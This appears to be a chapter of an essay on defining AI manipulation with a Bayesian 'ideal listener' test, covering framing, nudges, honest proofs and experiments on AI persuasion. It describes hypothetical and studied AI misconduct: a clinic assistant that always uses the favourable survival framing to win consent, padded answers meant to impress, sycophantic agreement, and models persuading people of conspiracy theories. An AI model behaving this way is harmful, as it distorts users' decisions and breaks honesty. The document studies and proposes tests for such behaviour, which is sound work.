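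Neither choice is satisfactory. If the ideal listener always keeps their old desires, then anything that moves people to act by changing what they care about is manipulative, including reading a novel or having a grandchild. If the ideal listener always adopts the new desires, no such influence is manipulative, even when an assistant brainwashes somebody, as long as it does not change their beliefs.

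Golden Rule appeals show how hard it can be to tell beliefs and desires apart. A man plays loud music at night, and his neighbour asks how he would feel if he had to get up at five. He might realise that the noise bothers his neighbour more than he had thought. This is a change of belief, and the verifier can check whether the new belief is accurate. Or he might have known all along and only now begun to care, in which case there is no change of belief to assess under the Bayesian definition. Most people would say the neighbour did nothing wrong in either case.

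Guilt is similar. Noggle suggests that making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral. Judging this requires a view about which plans are immoral, which evidence about the listener's updating can't provide.

### Byrnes's argument that no principled line exists

Steven Byrnes, who reviewed attempts to define manipulation for use in an AI's motives, doubts that anyone can separate good changes of desire from bad ones in a principled way. He starts from how people ordinarily think about manipulation. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people treat this as Bob's doing because they trace it to his will and wishes.

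Byrnes argues that this way of thinking treats a person's will as uncaused. Everything people want has causes, such as hormones, upbringing and what other people have told them. An AI that understood someone well enough could predict how each thing it said would change what they wanted, even if it said only true things. It would find no point in the chain of causes where outside influence stopped and the person's own will began.

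Byrnes argues that we can't instead compare a person's new desires with what they really want, because human goals are too unsettled. People don't fully know what they want from the long-term future and are still working it out, partly by talking to each other. Different conversations could lead the same person to different goals, and nothing fixed determines which goals are the right ones. He adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

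He also considers an AI that supplies information but is indifferent to what people end up wanting. He rejects this because a good explanation takes planning. A teacher has to notice where a student is confused and try to fix it. An AI that explained difficult ideas well would likewise have to aim at changing people's beliefs, which will often change their desires too.

Max Harms, who had proposed penalising an AI for changing people's values at all, replied that he meant only their ultimate goals. If an AI tells him that a shop is closed, he changes his plan to go there but still wants what he was going to buy. This distinction helps because the Bayesian definition can judge changes of plan like this one, which come from changes of belief. But Harms agrees that an AI could warp his values by telling him a series of facts. He also concedes that his proposal would discourage an AI from discussing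 the history of philosophy, which might change somebody's values for the better.

Another commenter thinks the line between help and manipulation doesn't have to be exact, and that people could draw it case by case. Byrnes worries that an AI could gradually shift the human judgement this relies on. This is a serious problem for a powerful system that influences a whole culture for decades, but less serious for a verifier judging one conversation with a sales assistant. That conversation is unlikely to have changed the verifier's standards.

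Another reply is that we can define deception without mentioning free will, as one party causing another to believe something false, and the second acting on that belief in a way that serves the first. This seems right, and it protects the main part of the Bayesian definition. Whether a house is at risk of flooding doesn't depend on what its owner wants, and the ideal listener's belief about the risk follows from the prior and the likelihoods. Byrnes's argument limits what the definition can cover, but it doesn't show that the definition fails for beliefs.

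A developer who accepts this should promise only that its assistant will not exploit mistakes in how users update their beliefs, and write a separate rule about desires. For example, the assistant could avoid trying to change what users ultimately want unless they ask it to. A smoker who wanted help quitting could then ask for frightening pictures. The rule wouldn't satisfy Byrnes, because an earlier conversation might have led the smoker to ask. But a verifier could check whether an assistant was following it.

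### "90% survive" and "10% die"

*Which Way to Nudge* (Goldin 2016) cites a study by Redelmeier and colleagues in which more patients chose a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% death rate. The two descriptions are logically equivalent. *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, mentions experiments outside medicine in which people rated beef more highly when it was labeled "75% lean" rather than "25% fat", and gave more money to research teams after hearing about their successes than after hearing about their failures.

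On the simplest view, people whose choice changes when the same problem is worded differently are making a mistake. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that any theory of rational choice must treat equivalent descriptions of a problem in the same way. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio between two such descriptions is 1, so an ideal listener would make the same decision after either.

Even on this view, the verifier can't tell from the framing effect alone which description is manipulative. Suppose a patient would accept an operation after hearing "90% survive" and refuse it after hearing "10% die". If an ideal listener with the patient's values would refuse, a surgeon who gets his agreement by saying "90% survive" has manipulated him. If the ideal listener would accept, that description leads the patient to the right decision, and anyone who wanted him to refuse could have manipulated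 him by saying "10% die".

### What a choice of words can reveal

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie argue that people can learn something from how a speaker chooses to describe the facts. They call two descriptions "information equivalent" if the speaker's choice between them supports no inference relevant to the listener's decision. Logically equivalent descriptions often fail this test. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half full" if it was empty a moment ago, so someone who hears "half full" can infer that the glass is more likely to have been empty.

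Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, set out the argument formally. Suppose a speaker chooses between descriptions A and B, and is more likely to choose A if some condition C holds. Then

P(C | speaker says A) > P(C | speaker says B)

A speaker who is more likely to say A when C holds is less likely to say B when C holds. Hearing A therefore has a likelihood ratio above 1 for C, and hearing B has a ratio below 1.

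They also explain that a patient whose doctor tells him A knows both A and that his doctor said A. This second fact is different from his doctor's having said B, even if A and B are logically equivalent. The opposite view is tempting because anything that follows from A also follows from an equivalent B.

Suppose the patient thinks there is a 50% chance that the operation is better for him than drugs. When it is better, doctors say "90% survive" 80% of the time and "10% die" the other 20%. When it is worse, they say "90% survive" 40% of the time and "10% die" the other 60%. He is twice as likely to hear "90% survive" if the operation is better, so hearing it raises his belief to 67%. He is only a third as likely to hear "10% die" if the operation is better, so hearing that lowers his belief to 25%. If he wants the operation whenever the chance that it is better is above 60%, he would show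 a framing effect without making any mistake, because he should accept after the first description and refuse after the second.

Levy extends this idea to nudges, which are changes to how people encounter a choice that leave all their options open. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that well-designed nudges work by giving people reasons. A default option or a favourable description is often an implicit recommendation, which it is rational to take into account.

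One of Levy's examples is an experiment on lung specialists. Given a patient's symptoms, 54% of them ordered a CT scan. When the researchers told others that somebody had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias because they thought the decision should depend only on the symptoms. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence too.

Levy accepts that people sometimes respond as if to a recommendation when nobody has made one. Candidates at the top of a ballot get slightly more votes, even though officials set the order alphabetically or by lot. An ideal listener who knew how the order was set would ignore it.

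These arguments show that listeners can be right to respond to a description, but not that they respond by the right amount. Sher and McKenzie claim only that leaked information justifies the usual effects "qualitatively", meaning that it explains their direction. A patient who went from 50% to 90% on hearing "90% survive" would have moved in the right direction, but 23 points too far. The traditional explanation, that "lean" just has more pleasant associations, also remains possible. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with the idea that listeners infer a hidden meaning, such as that most beef is less lean than this.

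For some kinds of framing, the case that the speaker's wording leaks information is weaker. In a well-known problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes are described by how many people will die, most people prefer the gamble. In their encyclopedia entry, Sher and McKenzie say it is an open question whether the speaker's choice of words can justify this reversal.

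### A speaker who always picks the favourable description

The patient's inference works only because doctors choose their words differently in different situations. Suppose he is instead talking to a clinic's AI assistant whose developer trained it to get as many patients as possible to agree to operations. It says "90% survive" whether or not the operation is better for the patient, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an ideal listener who knows this stays at 50%. The patient assumes the assistant chooses its words as a doctor would, so he moves to 67% and agrees. The excess shift is 17 points, and since he needed more than 60% to agree, this is also manipulation under the action version.

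The assistant has imitated a signal that doctors give only some of the time, without saying anything false or leaving out any facts about survival. As with selected facts, this counts as manipulation under the definition only if the ideal listener knows how the assistant chooses what to say.

Honest doctors also lose out, because once patients suspect that many speakers always say "90% survive", they learn less from the phrase when a doctor uses it sincerely.

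*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) describes the same danger for nudges in general. Parmer argues that people can reason well while being nudged, because many of the shortcuts that nudges rely on are good rules. But designers can therefore count on people's good reasoning to lead them where the designers want. Levy similarly thinks that badly chosen defaults and descriptions are like lies, in that they give people bad reasons without bypassing their reasoning.

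A verifier could judge an assistant's framing in four steps:

1. Give the same facts to similar people in both forms, and measure whether their beliefs or decisions differ. If they don't, there is nothing to judge.
2. Find out how the assistant chooses its wording, and how often it would have used the same words if the truth had been different. This gives the likelihood ratio.
3. Compare the listeners' responses with the response of an ideal listener who knows that ratio.
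4. Check whether some other wording would have left listeners closer to the ideal.

The second step is easier with an AI system than with a doctor. A tester can run the assistant thousands of times on cases where the operation is the better choice and cases where it is the worse one, and count how often each description appears.

### The defence that some description is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges often say that deliberately choosing a description can't be manipulative, because the speaker has to choose one anyway. A doctor must give the survival rate, the death rate, or both, and if she gives both, one must come first.

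People can't escape all non-rational influence, but Noggle argues that this doesn't make it acceptable to use such influence on purpose. In Noggle's example, Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse what Jones did.

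The answer works well against the clinic's assistant. The assistant had to use some description, but it did not have to use the favourable one every time. It could have given both in a fixed order or chosen between them at random. If it tells patients how it chooses, they have no reason to take its wording as a recommendation.

However, Noggle's answer relies on Jones having acted deliberately, and intentions play no part in the distance and action versions of the test. Suppose an ideal listener would agree to the operation in 60 cases out of 100, while real patients would agree in 75 if they heard the survival rate and in 45 if they heard the death rate. Whichever rate an honest doctor gives, at least 15 patients in 100 will decide differently from an ideal listener. Under a test based only on effects, she would be a manipulator either way.

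The definition should therefore take into account what else the speaker could have said. If giving both rates brings the number of patients who agree down to 62, a doctor who gives only the survival rate is responsible for an avoidable distortion. If she gives both, she has done what she could and hasn't exploited the error that remains.

### Agreement without much change of belief

A framing effect can change what people do while barely changing what they believe. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* appears to show this. Listeners whose instructions didn't explain Bayesian persuasion raised their beliefs by only 0.04, yet they accepted about as often as listeners whose instructions did explain it. But the listeners were language models. In an analysis added later, the researchers ran 9,720 dialogues with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and recorded its stated belief before and after each one. The study's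 25 human participants were AI researchers and students who compared pairs of messages and said which was more persuasive. The study didn't measure whether the messages changed their own beliefs or decisions.

The small change in belief may also matter more than it seems. In one of the paper's scenarios, Alice wants her neighbour Bob to try vertical farming. Bob thinks there is an 80% chance it will work. He gains 1 if it works and loses 5 if it doesn't, so he should agree only if the chance is above about 83%. A rise of 0.04 would take him to 84%, which is just enough.

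Bob's agreement wouldn't be manipulation under the action version either. In all of these dialogues, the speaker used Bayesian persuasion, which here means admitting how often it would recommend the proposal even if the proposal were bad. In Bob's case, it would do so 30% of the time, compared with 100% if the proposal were good. An honest recommendation on these terms should raise his belief that the proposal is good from 80% to 93%, so an ideal listener would agree too.

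Another possible explanation is that models are too agreeable. In the paper's other tests, the smaller models accepted most proposals, which the researchers suspect is due to sycophancy. A sycophantic model can say yes without changing its assessment of farming, so its answer differs from a patient's response to a survival rate.

Two further results are more informative about framing. Listeners understood the rate correctly when the speaker made its admission as part of an explicit calculation, but underestimated it by about 0.09 on average when the same admission was in everyday language. If Bob thought the rate was 21%, he would reach 95%, so the everyday wording would have produced an excess shift of 2 points by making him trust Alice too much.

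The researchers also replaced some of the explicit calculations with ones that looked the same but had nothing to do with the decision. Among listeners who knew about Bayesian persuasion, acceptance fell only from 80% to 75%, compared with 56% for calculations with errors. Some of the human participants said the calculations made the message seem authoritative, even when they hadn't fully checked them. A verifier should therefore test dry, technical messages as carefully as emotional ones, for example by replacing the numbers with irrelevant ones and measuring how much of the effect remains.

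## Judging honest arguments

Those calculations could persuade a listener just by looking rigorous. The Bayesian definition also has trouble with proofs that are actually valid, because an ideal listener already knows everything that anyone could prove, so a proof would not change its beliefs.

### A proof that moves only imperfect listeners

Suppose a student asks an AI tutor whether 2,047 is prime. She knows that 2² − 1, 2³ − 1, 2⁵ − 1 and 2⁷ − 1 are all prime, and that 2,047 is the next number in the series, 2¹¹ − 1. She therefore thinks there is only a 30% chance that it isn't prime. The tutor replies that 23 × 89 = 2,047. She does the multiplication herself and becomes 99% sure that 2,047 isn't prime, allowing 1% for a mistake in her arithmetic.

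A perfect Bayesian would never doubt a true mathematical statement. If one claim implies another, the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in the second as in the first. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a true mathematical statement follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the statement as of 1 + 1 = 2. The idealisation that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes is called logical omniscience.

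The factorisation therefore leaves the ideal listener at 100%, and it changes the student's belief only because she isn't ideal. Taken literally, the one-sentence definition implies that the tutor has manipulated her. The mechanism version implies the same, since the tutor would have had nothing to gain by sending the factorisation to an ideal listener. The same is true of an accountant who adds up figures the client has already seen.

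It isn't clear which prior the ideal listener should start from. So far it has started from the real person's prior, but a real person can be 30% sure of a true statement of arithmetic, and a perfect Bayesian can't. The verifier therefore has to decide what the ideal listener is allowed not to know, and there are at least three ways to do this.

### Scoring the distance from the ideal belief

The simplest fix is to compare only where the student and the ideal listener end up, ignoring whether the ideal listener moved. The student is at 99% and the ideal listener is at 100%, so her excess shift is −1 percentage point. The tutor then doesn't count as manipulative under either the distance or the action version.

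Unfortunately, the definition also clears anyone who gives a bad proof of a true claim. Suppose the tutor tells another student that 2,047 can't be prime because it ends in 7. The argument is worthless, since 17 also ends in 7 and is prime. But if the student believes it and his confidence that 2,047 isn't prime rises from 30% to 99%, his excess shift is also −1 point. An assistant could therefore use any trick without counting as manipulative, as long as its mathematical conclusions were true.

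This repair is also too harsh on honest people who turn out to be wrong. Suppose a teacher who has never tried to factorise 2,047 cites the earlier primes in the series as a reason to think it is prime too. A third student's confidence that it is prime rises from 50% to 70%. The ideal listener's confidence is 0%, so the teacher has produced an excess shift of 70 points by offering sensible evidence. If the question were an unsolved problem, nobody could calculate the score.

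### Letting the ideal listener learn logic

Another repair comes from Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), which answers a puzzle in the philosophy of science raised by Clark Glymour. In 1915, Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. A Bayesian who is already certain of a fact can't learn anything from it, so it seems that Einstein should not have become more confident in his theory. Garber answers that Einstein became more confident because he learned that his theory entailed the oddity.

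Garber treats "the theory entails the observation" as a single sentence, without analyzing its internal structure, so that this discovery can count as evidence. The reasoner can give the sentence any probability between 0 and 1. They still have to respect simple logic, so if the theory is true and entails the observation, the observation must be true. But they don't have to see every entailment in advance. Garber compares this kind of Bayesian reasoning to a hand-held calculator used for one problem at a time, and contrasts it with a scientific robot that handles every problem at once.

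In Garber's numerical example, a scientist gives a theory a 40% chance of being true. She also gives a 40% chance that the theory entails a known observation, and a 30% chance that both are true. When she discovers the entailment, her confidence in the theory should rise to 30/40, or 75%. The discovery has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises her odds from 2:3 to 3:1.

The student's case works the same way. Her ideal listener can now be unsure whether 2,047 is prime. Suppose a factorisation that survives her own check is 230 times as likely if the number isn't prime as if it is. Then her odds that it isn't prime should rise from 3:7 to 690:7, or from 30% to 99%, and her excess shift is zero. The remark about ending in 7 has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the ideal listener stays at 30% and the student who believed it has an excess shift of 69 points. The teacher is also cleared of manipulation,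 provided the third student gave the earlier primes no more weight than they deserved.

| What the student hears | One-sentence definition, taken literally | Distance from an all-knowing listener | Ideal listener who can learn logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 × 89 = 2,047 | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| It ends in 7, so it isn't prime | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
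| The earlier numbers in the series were prime, so this one may be | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |

This repair gets all three cases right, but it lets through errors that the ideal listener can't detect. Suppose the tutor gives a long proof with a subtle mistake. An ideal listener who can't find the mistake has to treat the proof like any other long proof from this tutor. If the tutor's long proofs are usually correct, the ideal listener will be as convinced as the real student. The verifier must therefore decide how good the ideal listener is at checking arguments.

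The verifier also has to supply the likelihoods. Garber proves that, for almost any starting probabilities, there are infinitely many consistent ways to assign the remaining probabilities so that discovering an entailment raises confidence in the theory. This shows that such an update is possible, but not how large it should be. For an AI tutor, a tester could get a rough figure by collecting proofs that passed a student's check and counting how many were correct.

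Philosophers still disagree about whether Garber solved the original puzzle. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that the approach has serious internal difficulties and cannot solve it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that two more recent versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. A verifier only needs to model a listener as unsure of some arithmetic, not explain what Einstein learned in 1915. Still, Howson's criticism is a reason to treat Garber's method as a useful model rather than a finished theory.

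### Using a bounded standard

Garrabrant and colleagues drop the assumption of perfect rationality and ask what a reasoner with limited computing power should believe. They treat the reasoner's beliefs as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who is 30% confident in the statement will buy or sell a share for 30 cents. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices over time while risking only a limited amount.

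They also give an algorithm that meets this standard. It learns patterns in mathematics long before it can prove the individual statements. For example, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, which is sensible when it has no quick way to compute the digit.

The market picture helps explain why the tutor seems innocent. Before the student saw the factorisation, anyone who knew the answer could have bought shares in "2,047 is not prime" from her for 30 cents each and collected $1 per share. The factorisation removes this opportunity. A bogus proof of a falsehood creates one, because someone who believes it will pay 99 cents for a worthless share.

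However, a verifier can't use this standard to judge whether a particular message was manipulative. The standard applies to a reasoner's beliefs over unlimited time, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing those beliefs on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the reasoner meets it. A student who jumped to 99% because 2,047 ends in 7 could still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their own algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Repeated exploitation may be a useful test of an assistant over thousands of conversations, but for a single message the verifier needs a standard closer to Garber's listener.

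### A sound argument accepted for a bad reason

Even with a suitable ideal listener, a person can reach the right belief without following the argument for it. Suppose a man is deciding whether to replace his boiler with a heat pump. He will do it if he thinks the chance of saving money is above 60%, and he starts at 40%. An AI assistant honestly gives him twelve relevant points about his house and his bills. Together, they have a likelihood ratio of 6, so an ideal listener would move to 80%.

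The man also moves to 80%, but he only skims the answer. He is impressed by the twelve points and by how sure the assistant sounds. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the connection between a belief and the reasons someone holds it for, and Godden (2015) brings this idea into the theory of argument. The man has good reasons available, but his belief isn't based on them.

The assistant was honest and the argument was good, and the only thing wrong is the cause of the man's change of mind. His excess shift is zero, so neither the distance version nor the action version detects anything. These are the results if we vary the assistant's aim and the quality of the argument as well, supposing that a weak argument would take an ideal listener only to 50%:

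| Assistant | Argument | What persuades the man | His belief | Ideal listener's belief | Distance and action versions | Mechanism version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Sound | The reasoning | 80% | 80% | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Honest | Sound | Length and tone | 80% | 80% | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Honest but mistaken | Weak | Length and tone | 80% | 50% | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
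| Pads its answer to impress him | Weak | Length and tone | 80% | 50% | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Pads its answer to impress him | Sound | Length and tone | 80% | 80% | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |

An honest assistant that makes a mistake counts as a manipulator under the distance and action versions. That label seems wrong, although the assistant's developer would still want to know that a weak argument had worked so well. The assistant is not a manipulator under the mechanism version, because it would have given anyone the same answer.

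The assistant that pads a sound argument is harder to judge. It padded the argument to impress the man, and it might have done the same with a poor one. But the padded answer would also have persuaded an ideal listener, so his weakness made no difference to the result. We can see the problem only in the assistant's other answers, some of which will have padding but no sound argument.

The man also wasn't harmed this time, but he would have reached 80% even if the twelve points had been nonsense. As with dry, technical messages, a tester can replace the points with irrelevant ones of the same length and tone, and see whether similar people change their beliefs just as much. If they do, the assistant's success doesn't depend on the quality of its arguments, and its users are relying entirely on its honesty.

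### When a fallacy is good evidence

Being impressed by how an argument looks or who makes it isn't always a mistake. Textbooks list many kinds of argument as fallacies, including the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, examine this one along with circular arguments and slippery slopes. In each case they find widely accepted arguments with the same structure, and they conclude that the bad examples fail because of their content. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, develop this into a Bayesian theory in which the same form of argument can be strong or weak.

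For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that a new drug is safe, and somebody argues that it must be safe because a trial found no serious side effects. If the trial was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a serious side effect, finding nothing is ten times as likely if the drug is safe as if it is not, so an ideal listener should move to about 98%. If the trial was so small that it had only a 10% chance of detecting one, the same argument, word for word, should move the ideal listener only to about 82%.

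An appeal to authority works in a similar way. The car buyer who believed the mechanic's report didn't inspect the gearbox himself, but the mechanic's track record gave the report a likelihood ratio of 6. Forbidding an assistant to cite experts would deprive people of some of the best evidence they can get.

Under this account, not every appeal to ignorance or authority is acceptable. The verifier has to estimate how likely the argument would have been if the conclusion were false, which is often hard. A developer could defend almost any fallacy by choosing a generous likelihood ratio, so it should have to show where the ratio came from.

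The length of an argument can be evidence too. Suppose a human adviser can think of twelve plausible points in favour of a heat pump for 60% of the houses where it would save money, and for 20% of the others. On seeing twelve points, even without reading them, the man should raise his probability that a heat pump would save him money from 40% to 67%. But a language model can write twelve plausible points for any house, so if he treats it like a human adviser, he will take its long answers as stronger evidence than they are.

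### Why AI arguments persuade people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or giving facts and evidence.

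Instructing models to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions.

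The researchers checked 466,769 of the claims and rated 81% as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. After allowing for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This second result is weak evidence, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

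Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, later tested whether the amount of information affects persuasion. They found that AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. When they limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it reply about as slowly, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which suggests that people weren't just impressed by long messages.

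But participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

The researchers offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that a listener cares about, or listeners might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The researchers can't tell from their data which explanation is right. An ideal listener could respond in either of the first two ways. An ideal listener could also respond in the third way if only speakers with a good case could produce so many arguments, but an AI can produce that many for a weak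 case too.

### What the conspiracy dialogues add

The Bayesian definition is hard to apply to political attitudes, because agreement with a policy isn't a probability that could be right or wrong. It is easier to apply to conspiracy theories, since most make factual claims. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) lowered belief in these theories in an experiment with 2,190 participants. According to an influential view, such beliefs resist counterevidence because they meet psychological needs. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the evidence wasn't convincing enough or didn't address each person's own reasons, so they had GPT-4 Turbo tailor its evidence to each believer.

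A follow-up, *Just the facts*, varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 participants. The effect persisted when the AI was concise and when it gave information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that in another experiment, with nearly 1,000 participants, the effect didn't depend on whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. These results make it unlikely that fluency or the authority of a machine caused most of the effect.

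Experiments in which the AI argued only against conspiracy theories don't show that people can tell good evidence from bad. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both sides in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first study, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between these effects wasn't statistically significant.

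The truth did have some advantages. In the same study, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. When the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against them fell only from 12.9 to 11.0. The effect in favour fell partly because the AI sometimes ended up not arguing for the theory at all, but even when it did, its effect was about a third smaller than without the instruction. Some of the remaining effect probably came from facts that were true but selectively chosen.

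So people seem to respond to the content of what they hear, but they can do little to check whether it is true. Even a Bayesian has to give all claims the same weight if they can't tell which are false. A Bayesian would give every claim less weight when the speaker is unreliable, but these participants didn't know how unreliable their speaker was or that it had been told which side to take. They look more like listeners with a mistaken model of the speaker than like people who ignore evidence, although none of these experiments measured what an ideal listener would have believed.

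This makes the choice of ideal listener important for honest arguments too. Suppose the ideal listener knows that the AI was assigned its side at random and may invent evidence, but can't check its claims. This listener would learn very little from either conversation, so the AI that argued against a false theory would count as manipulative along with the one that argued for it. The test can separate the two only if the ideal listener can check claims against publicly available evidence. It then resembles Tarsney's test, in which the person has seen all the relevant public information.

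A developer can also create the problem unintentionally. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that it is easier to train a model to persuade than to explain things correctly, because anyone can report whether they were persuaded, but checking an explanation takes an expert. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose replies from a small and a large open-source model. This made the replies 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, though nobody had asked for less accuracy. To test whether such a system benefits from people's inability to check claims, a developer could repeat the training with participants who see a fact-check beside every reply, and see whether the system learns to choose different replies.

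## Comparing the definition with accounts of bypassed reason

The idea that manipulation "bypasses reason" is older and much better known than the Bayesian definition, and a developer could adopt it without estimating likelihoods. But it has several versions, which classify ordinary cases differently. Philosophers have also defined manipulation as damage to reasoning, as trickery and as pressure, and some of these accounts cover cases that the Bayesian definition misses.

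### Three ways to bypass reason

Taken literally, bypassing reason means changing what someone does without giving them anything to think about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with subliminal advertising. Suppose a cinema flashes "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience buys more Coke. Subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work this well, but if it did, it would clearly be manipulation. So would hypnosis and conditioning, if they worked as people imagine.

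Almost no other influence meets this standard. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip or believes an exaggeration has still thought about what to do. Users read a chatbot's messages and think about them, so a developer who promised only not to bypass deliberation in this sense would be promising very little.

In a more influential version, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers framing effects, misdirection and gaslighting, which is making people doubt their own judgement. The usual counterexamples are nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard not to notice. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy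 him, but it doesn't fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, because he isn't hiding what he wants.

Alan Strudler counts an influence as manipulation if it works only because people don't know how it is changing their behaviour. The Bayesian definition gives much the same results if the ideal listener knows how the sender chooses messages. The shop's hand-picked testimonial, for example, works because the customer doesn't allow for the picking. But if the shop says that it picked the testimonial and even explains base-rate neglect, and the customer makes the mistake anyway, there is still an excess shift even though nothing is hidden.

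The third version comes from Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This could mean that manipulators bring non-rational influences into a person's deliberation. In the credit card advertisement, for example, the customer sees the happy, elegant people and thinks about them, but they are no reason to borrow money. But many innocent influences are also non-rational. The encyclopedia's examples include graphic warnings and dressing up for a job interview. One smart outfit is poor evidence of what somebody is like from day to day, but it would be odd to call wearing it manipulation.

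### Does the Bayesian standard escape the dilemma?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, revised in March 2026, describes a dilemma for these versions. A strict reading of "bypassing reason" misses most manipulation, while a reading that covers every non-rational influence counts a lot of innocent behaviour as manipulation. A defender can widen "reason" so that some emotional appeals count as rational, but then has to say which ones, which is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

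The Bayesian standard at least defines reason. Suppose an interviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a candidate is conscientious, and that 95% of conscientious candidates wear a suit, as do 80% of the others. A suit should raise the estimate to 54%, while the lack of one should lower it to 20%. The candidate in a suit is mostly avoiding a bad signal that an ideal interviewer would notice too. That seems a good explanation of why dressing up is innocent.

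However, a real interviewer might be so impressed by the suit that her estimate rises to 75%. The excess shift is then 21 points, so under the distance version with a limit of 10 points, the candidate has manipulated her. Few people would accept this conclusion. The mechanism version avoids it because the candidate would have worn the suit for an ideal interviewer too.

The rest of the dilemma returns when a developer chooses the ideal listener. Almost nothing is manipulative if that listener shares all of the real person's assumptions about the evidence, as happened when the verifier inferred the snoring customer's likelihoods from his own reaction, but even a valid proof is manipulative if the listener knows everything, including all of mathematics. The developer has to choose a listener between these extremes, which means deciding what a patient can reasonably expect of a doctor, or how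 many steps of a proof a student should be able to check.

So the Bayesian standard only moves the dilemma, but this is still an improvement because a developer can specify the ideal listener in advance and apply the same one to every message. Two verifiers who disagree about a message can also find out whether they disagree about a likelihood or about what the listener should know. It is much harder to see what would settle a disagreement about whether a picture bypasses reason.

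### Damage to reasoning

Some philosophers have abandoned the idea that manipulation bypasses reason and say instead that manipulators make people reason worse. Jason Hanna argues that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo (2025) says that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those efforts fall short.

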